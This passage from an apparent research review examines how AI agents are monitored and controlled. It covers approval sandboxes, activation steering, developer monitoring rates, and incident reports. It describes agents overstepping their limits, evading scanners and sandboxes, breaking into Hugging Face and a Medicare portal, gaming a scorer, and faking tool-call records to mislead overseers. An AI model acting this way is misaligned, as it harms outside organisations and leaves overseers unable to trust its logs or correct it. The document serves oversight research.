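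Caper is fast enough for ordinary use. The median approval took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report, and the sandbox added roughly half a second to each allowed command. Caper's main limitation is that rollback restores only the container's files. Caper switches the network off because a command that could reach a remote system would take effect there before the approver decided. The invoice agent spends much of its time on remote systems. Caper could show the approver that one of the agent's commands had tried to contact the archive, but if the operator let the connection through, restoring a snapshot could not undo its effects there. Hostile code might also detect the sandbox and do nothing harmful until it ran outside, and neither set of tasks includes an attacker who tries this.

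### Harm from the interruption

Wu and colleagues report that the rate of safe outcomes on SABER was about the same with Caper (67.8%) as without any approval (66.6%). But safe outcomes include tasks that the agent declined or paused. The share of tasks it completed safely fell from 57.4% to 48.6%, a drop of about 60 tasks out of 682, while the share it declined or paused roughly doubled to 19.1%. The share that ended in neither harm nor a safe outcome also rose, from about 14% to about 25%, presumably because the agent couldn't find another way to finish. An operator may accept this trade-off more readily for payments and deletions than for routine work.

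An interruption can also cause damage directly. According to Willison, in a few of Rehberger's attacks the agent tried to stop harmful code that was already running, and auto mode blocked the attempt. A reviewer that checks only the command may not recognize that the agent is trying to stop something harmful.

Stopping an agent between two steps that belong together has a similar risk. Suppose the invoice agent switches off the company's automatic payments to correct an account number, and a monitor terminates the run before the agent switches them back on. Suppliers then go unpaid until somebody notices. The operator can reduce this risk by pausing the agent at points where its work is in a consistent state, or by giving it a fixed clean-up routine that runs after any stop. Waiting for such a point is unsuitable when the agent is trying to log in to a forbidden system, because the login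 could go through in the meantime.

### Steering and activation repair

Steering can leave the run going and change what the model computes instead. The simplest method adds a vector v to the activations h at one layer:

h′ = h + gαv

Here α sets the strength, and g is 1 when a detector fires and 0 otherwise. The vector v usually comes from comparing examples. *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, prompted models to show a trait such as flattery and then to avoid it, averaged the activations in each case, and used the difference as v. Subtracting v while the model wrote its answer weakened the trait, but strong steering also reduced the model's general capabilities.

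A cap interferes less because it acts only when the activations go too far in one direction. With v scaled to length 1 and a limit τ:

h′ = h − max(0, h · v − τ)v

If the activations measure 5 along the direction v and the limit is 3, the cap subtracts 2v. If they measure 2, it changes nothing, so the cap needs no separate detector. *The Assistant Axis*, a 2026 paper, set a minimum instead, along a direction linked to the model's usual assistant character. The models gave fewer harmful answers when users tried to push them into another persona, with little loss of ability.

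These methods push every flagged answer in one fixed direction. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, instead use a probe to choose the direction each time. In their test, a prompt pairs six nouns with six action words, adds 256 tokens of distracting text, and asks which word belongs to one of the nouns. A probe reads the answer from the model's activations. If it disagrees with the word the model was about to give, the system steers from the model's answer, e, towards the probe's answer, ĉ:

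h′ = h + α‖h‖ (μ_ĉ − μ_e) / ‖μ_ĉ − μ_e‖

μ_c is the average activation for answer c in the training examples, and α was 0.5. If the probe and the model agree, nothing changes. The system never sees the correct answer.

Ravulapalli and colleagues ran 1,200 trials on each of eight open models. They used a third of the trials to train the probe, a third to choose the layer and the last third to measure the results. Accuracy rose on all eight models, by 16.8 percentage points on average. The repair fixed 10% to 67% of the wrong answers, depending on the model, and left 64% to 97% of the right ones intact. The direction of the push mattered, since pushing in a random direction with the same force fixed only 2% to 18% of the wrong answers.

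Breaking correct answers matters most when a model rarely errs. Qwen2.5-14B was already right 89% of the time. In 400 scored trials, the repair fixed about 23 of its answers and broke about 20, so it was hardly worth doing. The repair raised the accuracy of Pythia-1.4B, a small and much weaker model, from 32% to 75%.

Success also depended on where the system intervened. When Ravulapalli and colleagues gave the system the correct answer as its target, it fixed only 18% of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's mistakes, so a perfect probe wouldn't have helped much there. In a separate replication without tuning for each model, the system fixed at most 19% of mistakes on four small models. Two earlier studies they cite, one on invented facts and one on a clinical task, found that steering failed to correct errors a probe could detect. None of this work tested agents, which often work with facts that change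 during a run. When a later instruction in the prompt replaced one of the pairs, the probe did little better than chance on the model's mistakes.

A repair like this might help if the invoice agent matched Harlow's total to the wrong supplier, because the right figure would be in the prompt and perhaps still in the activations. It wouldn't correct a bad goal, because it acts only when the model's answer conflicts with the probe's reading. An agent that set out to collect procurement data and then logged in to the archive would show no such conflict.

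## Observations from deployed systems

Developers who watch real use learn about bad runs only from a monitor, a complaint or a later search, unlike the researchers in most of the experiments so far. The developers' figures therefore cover only the misbehaviour they found.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. When a sandbox blocked it, it often kept trying, whereas earlier models would stop and return to the user.

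In one evaluation, the model had to find a way to train a small language model in fewer steps, a task from a public contest. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system, but the contest's instructions ask for submissions on the public site GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions. Because the sandbox blocked outside access, the model spent an hour finding a weakness in it and then published the result. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method. Six later record submissions cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

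In another case, the model found that other systems had submitted private solutions to the problem it was working on, and it tried to retrieve them from the evaluation's servers. A scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt. The model then disguised the credential to evade the scanner. OpenAI argues that each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence leads to something nobody would approve. The same is true of the invoice agent's run, in which reading a settings file, logging in and downloading a statement were all ordinary actions.

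The model's intent was easy to read in this case because it wrote, in both its reasoning and its comments to the user, that it was trying to get around the scanner. The safeguard seems to have failed because it checked one action at a time, so a monitor that read the whole run would have had a good chance of catching the attempt.

OpenAI paused internal access and built new tests from the failures. It also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained this model to remember them better. A new monitor checks the trajectory as it grows for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also made long sessions easier for users to inspect, then restored limited access.

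### The replay test

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal environments where the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low in severity. OpenAI gives no rates, so the improvement could have been, for example, from 2 in 10 to 5 in 10 or from 10 in 100 to 95 in 100.

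The test is also easier than live use in one respect, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to failures like these. Unseen cases would be a better test, like those Apollo Research used when it attacked Anthropic's auto mode. OpenAI adds that the model didn't necessarily repeat its misbehaviour in a replay, since its outputs vary and the reconstructed environments were imperfect.

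The severity ratings are debatable too. In one missed case, the model connected to other machines under its user's name without a good reason, and tried unsuccessfully to reach some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. Little harm followed, partly because these attempts failed, so an operator trying to predict the model's behavior might rate these cases as more serious.

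By July, several weeks after it began restoring access, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. This is mildly reassuring, but it depends on the new monitor detecting any circumvention, and it covers only one model's internal use. The next section covers the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that same month.

### How users supervise a coding agent

OpenAI's monitor leaves the final decision to the user, so it matters how closely users watch. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines this for Claude Code between late 2025 and early 2026. New users let the agent run without approving any actions in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions.

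Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to intervening when something needs correcting.

That interpretation is plausible, but the data have other explanations. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. People who reach 750 sessions may also have started out different from those who gave up after ten. And an interruption isn't necessarily a safety check. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and the next, at 17%, was that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of the corrections may have stopped an agent from exceeding its permissions, but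 Anthropic doesn't count those separately. It also doesn't measure how often users failed to interrupt when they should have.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January. A trajectory monitor would help most in turns this long, because a user is unlikely to watch every step.

Anthropic also studied 998,481 tool calls made through its API. It estimates that a person was involved in some way in 73% of them, and that 0.8%, or about 8,000, were irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Claude classified the calls, and a manual check found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true shares of calls with human involvement are probably lower. Anthropic couldn't link the calls into sessions, so a sequence like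 the one that evaded OpenAI's scanner would have appeared as unrelated actions.

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026. People typically made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. Reviewing only the plan would therefore miss much of the risk. The invoice agent's task, for example, was acceptable, but the way it found the statement caused the trouble.

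These figures describe habits that may already have changed, because Anthropic has since made automatic review the default in Claude Code.

### Counts from live monitoring

Anthropic has published the most detailed counts. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the company's figures for August 2026, when about 30,000 agents were working at once on its most-used internal platform. One monitor checks every action before it runs, and another reviews the activity afterwards. Anthropic's system cards add rates for particular models, such as Claude Opus 5. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a third-party summary, lists the rates for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview.

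Google DeepMind ran a prototype monitor on roughly 1 million internal coding tasks, according to Fortune (2026). It reviewed trajectories after the fact and passed suspicious ones to people. eWeek's *Google DeepMind Roadmap Sets Security Controls for AI Agents* summarises the findings.

| What the developer monitored | Unit | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research and engineering agents, before each action, August 2026 | Over 1 billion decisions | About 0.002% blocked |
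| The same agents, after the fact | Transcripts | 1 to 2 per 1,000 flagged; about 50 high-priority cases a week sent to people |
| Internal use of Claude Opus 5 | Monitored completions | Attempts to bypass restrictions or misuse a service in under 0.01% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Completions | Restrictions bypassed in under 0.01%; unauthorised data transfers in under 0.0002% |
| Google DeepMind's coding agents | About 1 million tasks | Most flagged events were misunderstandings or overeagerness |

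All three developers describe a similar problem. OpenAI's model was too persistent, DeepMind's agents were overeager, and Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 had bypassed restrictions to finish the user's task rather than to pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic's monitoring of Opus 5 also found no malicious actions, attempts to evade oversight, or sandbagging (deliberately performing below ability).

This agreement is good evidence that agents repeatedly overreach in pursuit of a task. It is weaker evidence that hidden goals are rare, because an agent that conceals its purpose is much harder to catch than one that openly works around an obstacle.

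### Why the rates aren't comparable

The reported rate of bad behavior depends on whether the developer counts completions or runs. If each agent run contained 200 completions, and each bad run contained just one bad completion, a rate of 0.01% of completions would be 2% of runs. An operator who wants to know how often an agent leaves its permitted scope needs the per-run rate.

Even two monitors from the same company can block actions at very different rates. In March, the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode mistakenly blocked 0.4% of real tool calls. That is nearly 200 times the share of decisions that Anthropic's internal monitor blocked in August, correctly or not. The internal agents may behave better, the internal monitor may look only for more serious problems, or a "decision" may be a smaller unit than a tool call. The published rates aren't enough to tell which of these explanations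 is right.

The number of blocks is also hard to interpret by itself. The monitor blocked one in 47,000 decisions, which comes to at least 21,000 blocks in August. Anthropic's agents may have attempted thousands of forbidden actions that month, or nearly all the blocks may have been false alarms.

Anthropic does publish a catch rate for another monitor, which it calls self-assessment. After answering a user, Claude writes a short hidden note on whether the conversation involved harmful activity. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, self-assessment has run on a large share of live traffic since June 2026. The monitor can't block anything. On Claude Fable 5, it identified 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

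The 78% measures agreement with the other classifier. If that classifier flags 80% of harmful conversations and all its flags are correct, self-assessment would catch between 62% and 82% of harmful conversations, depending on how many it catches that the classifier missed. Narrowing that range requires labels from another source. Self-assessment also looks mainly for harmful use by people, so its results reveal little about the model's own intent.

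### When a monitor finds nothing

A monitor may raise no alerts because the agents behaved well or because it wasn't observing them. In April 2026, Anthropic found that its classifiers for biological weapons hadn't been running on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap had lasted since May 2025.

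An internal setting switched off both blocking and logging by Anthropic's bioweapons filters for eleven months on platforms used by contractors, according to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. During that time, a count of blocked requests from those platforms would have been zero whatever the contractors asked. Anthropic later had a Claude model search the conversations, and it found 1,197 suspicious transcripts, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams, but no clear malicious use. Anthropic concluded that other problems it doesn't know about had become more likely.

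Repeating a search can uncover agent misbehaviour that an earlier search missed. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts had found three cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems during evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan had left out some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth case from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This search found the same four cases and no others as serious. That is much stronger evidence than the first scan gave that no similarly serious cases were missed, at least for misbehaviour that leaves such signs.

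Unintended actions can also go undetected for months. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police while working through example tasks on random web pages. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic found the submission 72 days later. The police had already marked it as spam, so it did little damage. Because of the delay, any count of unintended actions published in August would have omitted it.

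Anthropic warns in an October 2026 filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that its monitoring doesn't reach every deployment and may miss subtle or diffuse misbehaviour, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*.

### Planted cases and random checks

A developer can estimate how many bad runs a monitor misses by planting some among the real runs. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of the planted runs and also leads reviewers to 45 real bad runs. The developer can then estimate that about 50 real bad runs occurred. But if real misbehaviour is harder to spot and the monitor catches only 30% of it, the true number is 150. Planted runs therefore need to resemble real misbehaviour closely, including sequences of steps that each look harmless.

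Planted runs are also a simple way to check that a monitor is working at all. If Anthropic had used the contractor platforms to send a daily request that its classifiers should block, it could have discovered the gap within a day.

Developers can also have reviewers read a random sample of runs that no monitor flagged. If the reviewers read 3,000 and find nothing wrong, developers can be 95% confident that fewer than about one unflagged run in 1,000 is bad. Lowering that limit to one in 100,000 would require reading 300,000 runs and finding nothing wrong. Random checks are therefore better at finding common failures than rare ones, and they work only if reviewers can recognise a bad run.

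Planting an opportunity to misbehave tests the agent rather than the monitor. eWeek describes one such evaluation, published in May 2026, in which Gemini showed no unprompted scheming in a real internal setting and schemed in some tests only when the prompts encouraged independence, awareness of its situation or hidden goals. The result is encouraging, but Gemini might have behaved well because it recognised the planted opportunity.

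### Outside access

A company that grades its own monitoring decides what to count, which cases are serious and what to publish. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents and had it review a draft of the company's August 2026 risk report. According to iXBT, the model rated the report mostly candid but flagged one section as more reassuring than the full record justified and the most informative incident as missing. Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair, though a review by its own model is hardly independent.

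A researcher from METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving agent, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort (METR, 2026). METR still thinks current models would find this very hard, because monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the researcher almost immediately. This argument depends on models writing their plans down, so it would be weaker for a model like GPT-6 Astra, which sometimes writes almost nothing before it acts.

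Other outside reviews rely on much less material. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, also written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal version of the report. They could assess Anthropic's argument but couldn't check its counts against the transcripts. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions. Preparing for outside access can itself uncover incidents. Anthropic came across the transcripts containing its fourth incident while gathering material to share with METR.

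Most developers disclose far less than these three. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 leading agents and found that most of their developers share little information about safety. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes metrics for companies to track, including the number of incidents in which an AI system subverts oversight. To make these numbers comparable, developers would have to agree on what counts as an incident, and report how many runs they monitored and what share of planted cases their monitors caught.

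## Incident reports: what monitors saw and missed

The fullest incident reports so far describe how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. OpenAI published a technical report on the intrusion in August, and three outside researchers published their own account of the agents' behaviour the same day.

### The alerts and the responses

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox with no direct internet access, but they all installed software through the same internal package server. In May, agents on other tasks had started leaving notes for one another on that server, and some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team saw signs of both around 26 May.

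| Date (UTC) | What the agents did | What OpenAI saw and did |
|---|---|---|
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the package server | An alert about network scanning led responders to the evaluation and its message board. On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | A second alert led responders to the administrator-level compromise. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. |
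| 6–7 July | | OpenAI brought a rebuilt server online, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed cyber evaluations. |
| 8–10 July | Reached the internet again, built a new message board and found Hugging Face logins exposed online | No alert listed |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | No alert listed |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion. OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. |
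| 19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure | An alert came at 12:03. Responders began stopping runs at 17:37. |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion and told Hugging Face. |

The alert on 19 July came from a separate attack on OpenAI's infrastructure, six days after the Hugging Face intrusion had ended. While investigating it, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and had found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. These dates fit iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, in which people familiar with the investigation say OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was over and the FBI had been alerted.

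### Recording, noticing, interpreting and acting

An operator can fail to record what an agent does, fail to notice it, misinterpret it, or fail to act on it. Recording wasn't the main problem here, because investigators later recovered most of the agents' messages and reasoning.

On 27 June, responders noticed the activity and traced it to the right evaluation within about a day. They also found the message board. They then let the run continue, and the agents kept administrator access for another week.

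The response on 5 July was more forceful, but responders only partly understood the problem. They treated it as a compromised server and fixed the weaknesses they had found. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered. The fixes blocked one method but didn't change the agents' aim, which was to find any way around tasks they couldn't solve. If responders had known this, they could have expected the agents to look for another route. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, within about a day of the restart.

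From then until 19 July, OpenAI mostly failed to notice. It had monitors that read the chain of thought, but used them mainly on internal coding work, not on research runs like these.

The final delay was the five hours and 34 minutes between the alert on 19 July and the first attempts to stop the runs. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. A more sensitive monitor wouldn't have shortened this delay, because the alert had already arrived.

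### What an internal evaluation can show

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran without the classifiers, system prompts and auto-review that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI had removed these safeguards deliberately to measure the models' full capabilities. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, though a small share of the agents used the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

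The test also included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model has ever solved and that may be impossible. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when they were allowed more reasoning. Few operators would combine tasks like these with runs lasting several days and no safeguards. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, using the company's production software and system prompt could reduce the rate at which agents attacked infrastructure during the same test by more than a hundredfold. The incident is therefore very weak evidence of how often deployed agents would behave this way.

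It is more informative about the people and systems around the agents. Companies that deploy agents also connect them to shared servers, rely on on-call staff to interpret ambiguous alerts, and can set impossible tasks by accident. The invoice agent's task became impossible when the Harlow statement went missing from the folder, and the agent responded by using a login that nobody had meant it to use.

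### Reading the agents' intent afterwards

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Two of the investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices with about 1,300 transcripts, which included the full chains of thought, and 1.2 million entries from the main message board. Most entries were fragments of files. When reassembled, the entries formed over 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents, roughly 700 of which joined the attack.

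OpenAI's report describes the attack roughly as an attempt by the agents to find or steal solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Agents on the board had already worked out how to generate the answer to any task, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer they hadn't obtained in the intended way. In fact, OpenAI's scorer didn't read transcripts, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

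The investigators had a language model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Motive found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
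| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had been told to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the same model had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these labels closely, and they consider the top two motives hard to separate, since an agent might want another agent's records to learn about the scorer.

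The agents' behaviour gives some independent support for the scorer explanation. Agents seeking only answers should have stopped once they could generate them, but these agents went on to build tools for deceiving the scorer. One agent, which had organised much of the earlier cheating research, hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs under test. It seemed to lose interest in the attack when others found no connection, which fits a specific aim better than a general effort to collect data.

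A log of actions alone would probably have led to the wrong explanation. Someone would have to know about the agents' mistaken belief to see that the break-in was an attempt to fool the scorer, and that belief appeared in their reasoning and messages. The reasoning also showed that many agents knew the attack was unauthorized. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The investigators found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

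### How far to trust the reconstruction

Wijk and colleagues had too much text to read themselves, so they delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often accepted the view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

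To test how complete their data was, they picked 100 messages at random and searched for the agent that wrote each one. They found a likely author for 99 and the exact action for 93. They estimate that their data covers a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

An earlier set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, covered only about 30% of the activity. The investigators did not learn that agents had successfully faked parts of their transcripts until OpenAI gave them the larger set. An operator that investigates only the runs its monitor flagged could miss important behaviour in the same way.

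OpenAI also set the dates and agreed on the questions in advance, and it could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside the agreed scope, so the investigation doesn't independently support OpenAI's claims about them.

### Faked tool calls

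The agents' belief about the scorer also gave them a reason to tamper with their transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those the investigators read, contain faked tool calls. The agents had taken control of part of the software that ran their commands, so a transcript could show one command while the machine ran another. In one test, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST".

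All the faking that Wijk and colleagues found was small in scale and easy to spot. More careful faking would be harder to find, so 7% is better read as a minimum. Many agents also aimed to erase earlier entries. The investigators found no case where an agent succeeded, but they couldn't rule it out.

OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the transcripts it gave the investigators, which contain altered outputs. The report and the transcripts could both be accurate if the monitors read a separate record, or if OpenAI was referring to other attempts. OpenAI doesn't explain the discrepancy, which matters to anyone relying on those monitors.

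A hash chain doesn't help here because it can't detect an entry that was false when it was written. If the invoice agent had the same control over its tools, its log could show another search of the shared drive at 09:16:05 while the agent was logging in to the archive. The archive's access log would still show the login. In July, Hugging Face's records similarly linked the intrusion to OpenAI's server.

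The second record has to come from somewhere the agent can't reach. Some of OpenAI's agents broke out of their containers and took full control of the virtual machine around them, so even a recorder in that machine's operating system might not have been safe. Network equipment or the system at the other end of the connection would be a better source.

The agents manipulated other parts of their transcripts, but Wijk and colleagues searched for attempts to manipulate the chain of thought and found none, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. In that respect, the written reasoning in this incident was more trustworthy than the record of actions. One agent's transcript included the question of whether its thoughts were logged. The reasoning may become less trustworthy if future agents learn that monitors read it and can use it to stop them.

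### Would the newer safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI claims that its current reasoning monitor would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The timing is plausible, because agents regained internet access three days before they first extracted data from a Hugging Face server, at 04:38 on 11 July. They spent much of those three days writing openly about cheating, both in their reasoning and on the board.

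The claim is still weak evidence about the monitor. OpenAI tested it on an incident the company had already studied, and acknowledges that hindsight improved its ability to find this kind of behaviour. It also gives no false-positive rate. The evaluation launched tens of thousands of agents. If 20,000 of them had behaved well and the monitor had flagged 1% of those, staff would have faced 200 false alarms alongside the real ones.

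An earlier page from the monitor would have prevented the intrusion only if responders had then stopped the run. They had a real warning on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and decided to let the run continue.

OpenAI makes a similar claim about auto-review, in which a second model checks an agent's riskier actions before they run. OpenAI says that in preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. It doesn't say how many runs it tested, how it defined "dangerous", or how many harmless actions the reviewer would have flagged.

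Flagging most actions could be enough to stop a single agent, since blocking one early step may prevent all the later ones. It offers less protection when agents share what they learn. If a reviewer stops 99% of attempts and 700 agents each try once, seven get through on average. Assuming the outcomes are independent, the chance of stopping all 700 is less than one in a thousand. An agent that gets through could then give the others credentials or a working method. In OpenAI's April tests, Auto-review missed well over 1% of overreaching actions.

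Auto-review might also have missed the message board, because agents could post there with only the permissions they needed to install software. The faked tool calls are another difficulty, because an agent that can show one command and run a different one may get a reviewer to approve an action that never happens. The steps an agent takes to set up the faking are visible in its transcript, so the reviewer's best chance to catch it would be before it starts.

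As with OpenAI's replay test, unseen runs would give better evidence, especially if the testers included a realistic number of harmless runs and reported how many of those the safeguards interrupted.

### The 30-minute limits

OpenAI is extending its reasoning monitors to training and evaluation, with the goal of covering every workload where a model can use tools. It has also changed what happens after a flag:

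- OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor surfaces something concerning.
- The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. Those staff can end the experiment.
- If the paged teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
- OpenAI is building a way to terminate evaluations automatically if nobody responds within a short period.

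The third rule is the most important change because it makes pausing the default. On 27 June, staff could let the run continue because they judged the activity tolerable. Under the new rule, they could have continued it only by showing that the alert was false, but the alert was correct.

The rule might also have limited the damage on 19 July. If it had applied to the alert at 12:03, and staff had seen the page at once, they should have paused the runs by 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43.

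The limits' usefulness still depends largely on the monitor's precision. It may be hard to prove an alert false within half an hour when the transcripts run to millions of tokens, so each false alarm could stop a legitimate experiment. If that happens often, researchers will have a strong incentive to raise the threshold or define fewer alerts as severe. The limits also start only when a monitor raises an alert, so they would have done nothing about the eleven days in July without an alert.

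### How long other incidents went unnoticed

In June 2026, an OpenAI model carrying out an internal evaluation got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the model accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence of access to patient records, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

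The table compares this case with three stages of the events on OpenAI's package server and at Hugging Face.

| Incident | First known act | When OpenAI noticed | Delay | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents leaving notes on the package server | 12 May | Around 26 May | About 2 weeks | An internal team observed it |
| Administrator takeover of the server | 26 June | 5 July | 9 days | The server failed |
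| Hugging Face intrusion | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | An alert about a different attack |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Mid-August | About 8 weeks | A review of old runs after the Hugging Face incident |

None of these discoveries came from a monitor recognising the behaviour as it happened. The discovery through the overloaded server was especially lucky, because agents that sent less traffic might have kept their access for longer. Anthropic took 72 days to find the invented police tip described in the previous section, which is similar to OpenAI's delay over Medicare. Delays across the industry are probably longer than these examples suggest, because the table can't include cases that nobody has found yet.

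The often-quoted figure of 84 days for Medicare combines two failures. OpenAI took about eight weeks to notice the access and nearly four more to tell the agency. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI has since said that it wanted to finish its investigation first and should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It sent its warning on 10 September to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. They read it the next day and passed it to Australia's cyber security authorities on 15 September. They first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Better monitoring could have shortened the first eight weeks, but the rest of the delay depended on people deciding to pass on what they knew.

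Australia's prime minister said that the portal had repeatedly blocked the agent, which found ways around the blocks. Those blocks were warning signs, but the agency learned of the access from OpenAI's email. When a block stops a request without alerting anyone, a persistent agent has time to try another request.

Outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Someone had deleted the pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI then acknowledged that it hadn't publicly disclosed the episode. As with Hugging Face, useful evidence survived in a record kept by someone other than the agents' developer.

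Reporting deadlines can shorten the time between noticing an incident and telling others about it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. These reports go to regulators, and a wiki full of agents' notes doesn't clearly fall into either category. The deadlines also start only when the company becomes aware of the incident, so a rule like this would not have shortened the first eight weeks of the Medicare delay.

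## Studies and surveys of the people who oversee these systems

OpenAI's responders had the right evidence when they traced the June network scanning to an evaluation, but they still let the run continue. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test what people notice when they read an agent's requests, traces or reasoning. The results are mostly discouraging, although some interfaces seem to help.

### Approving one action at a time

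An approval prompt usually shows only the agent's next step, and the problem may have started several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent reconciling supplier invoices for a user who wants the outside auditor to receive only the totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved both the tool and the recipient, so the request looks fine.

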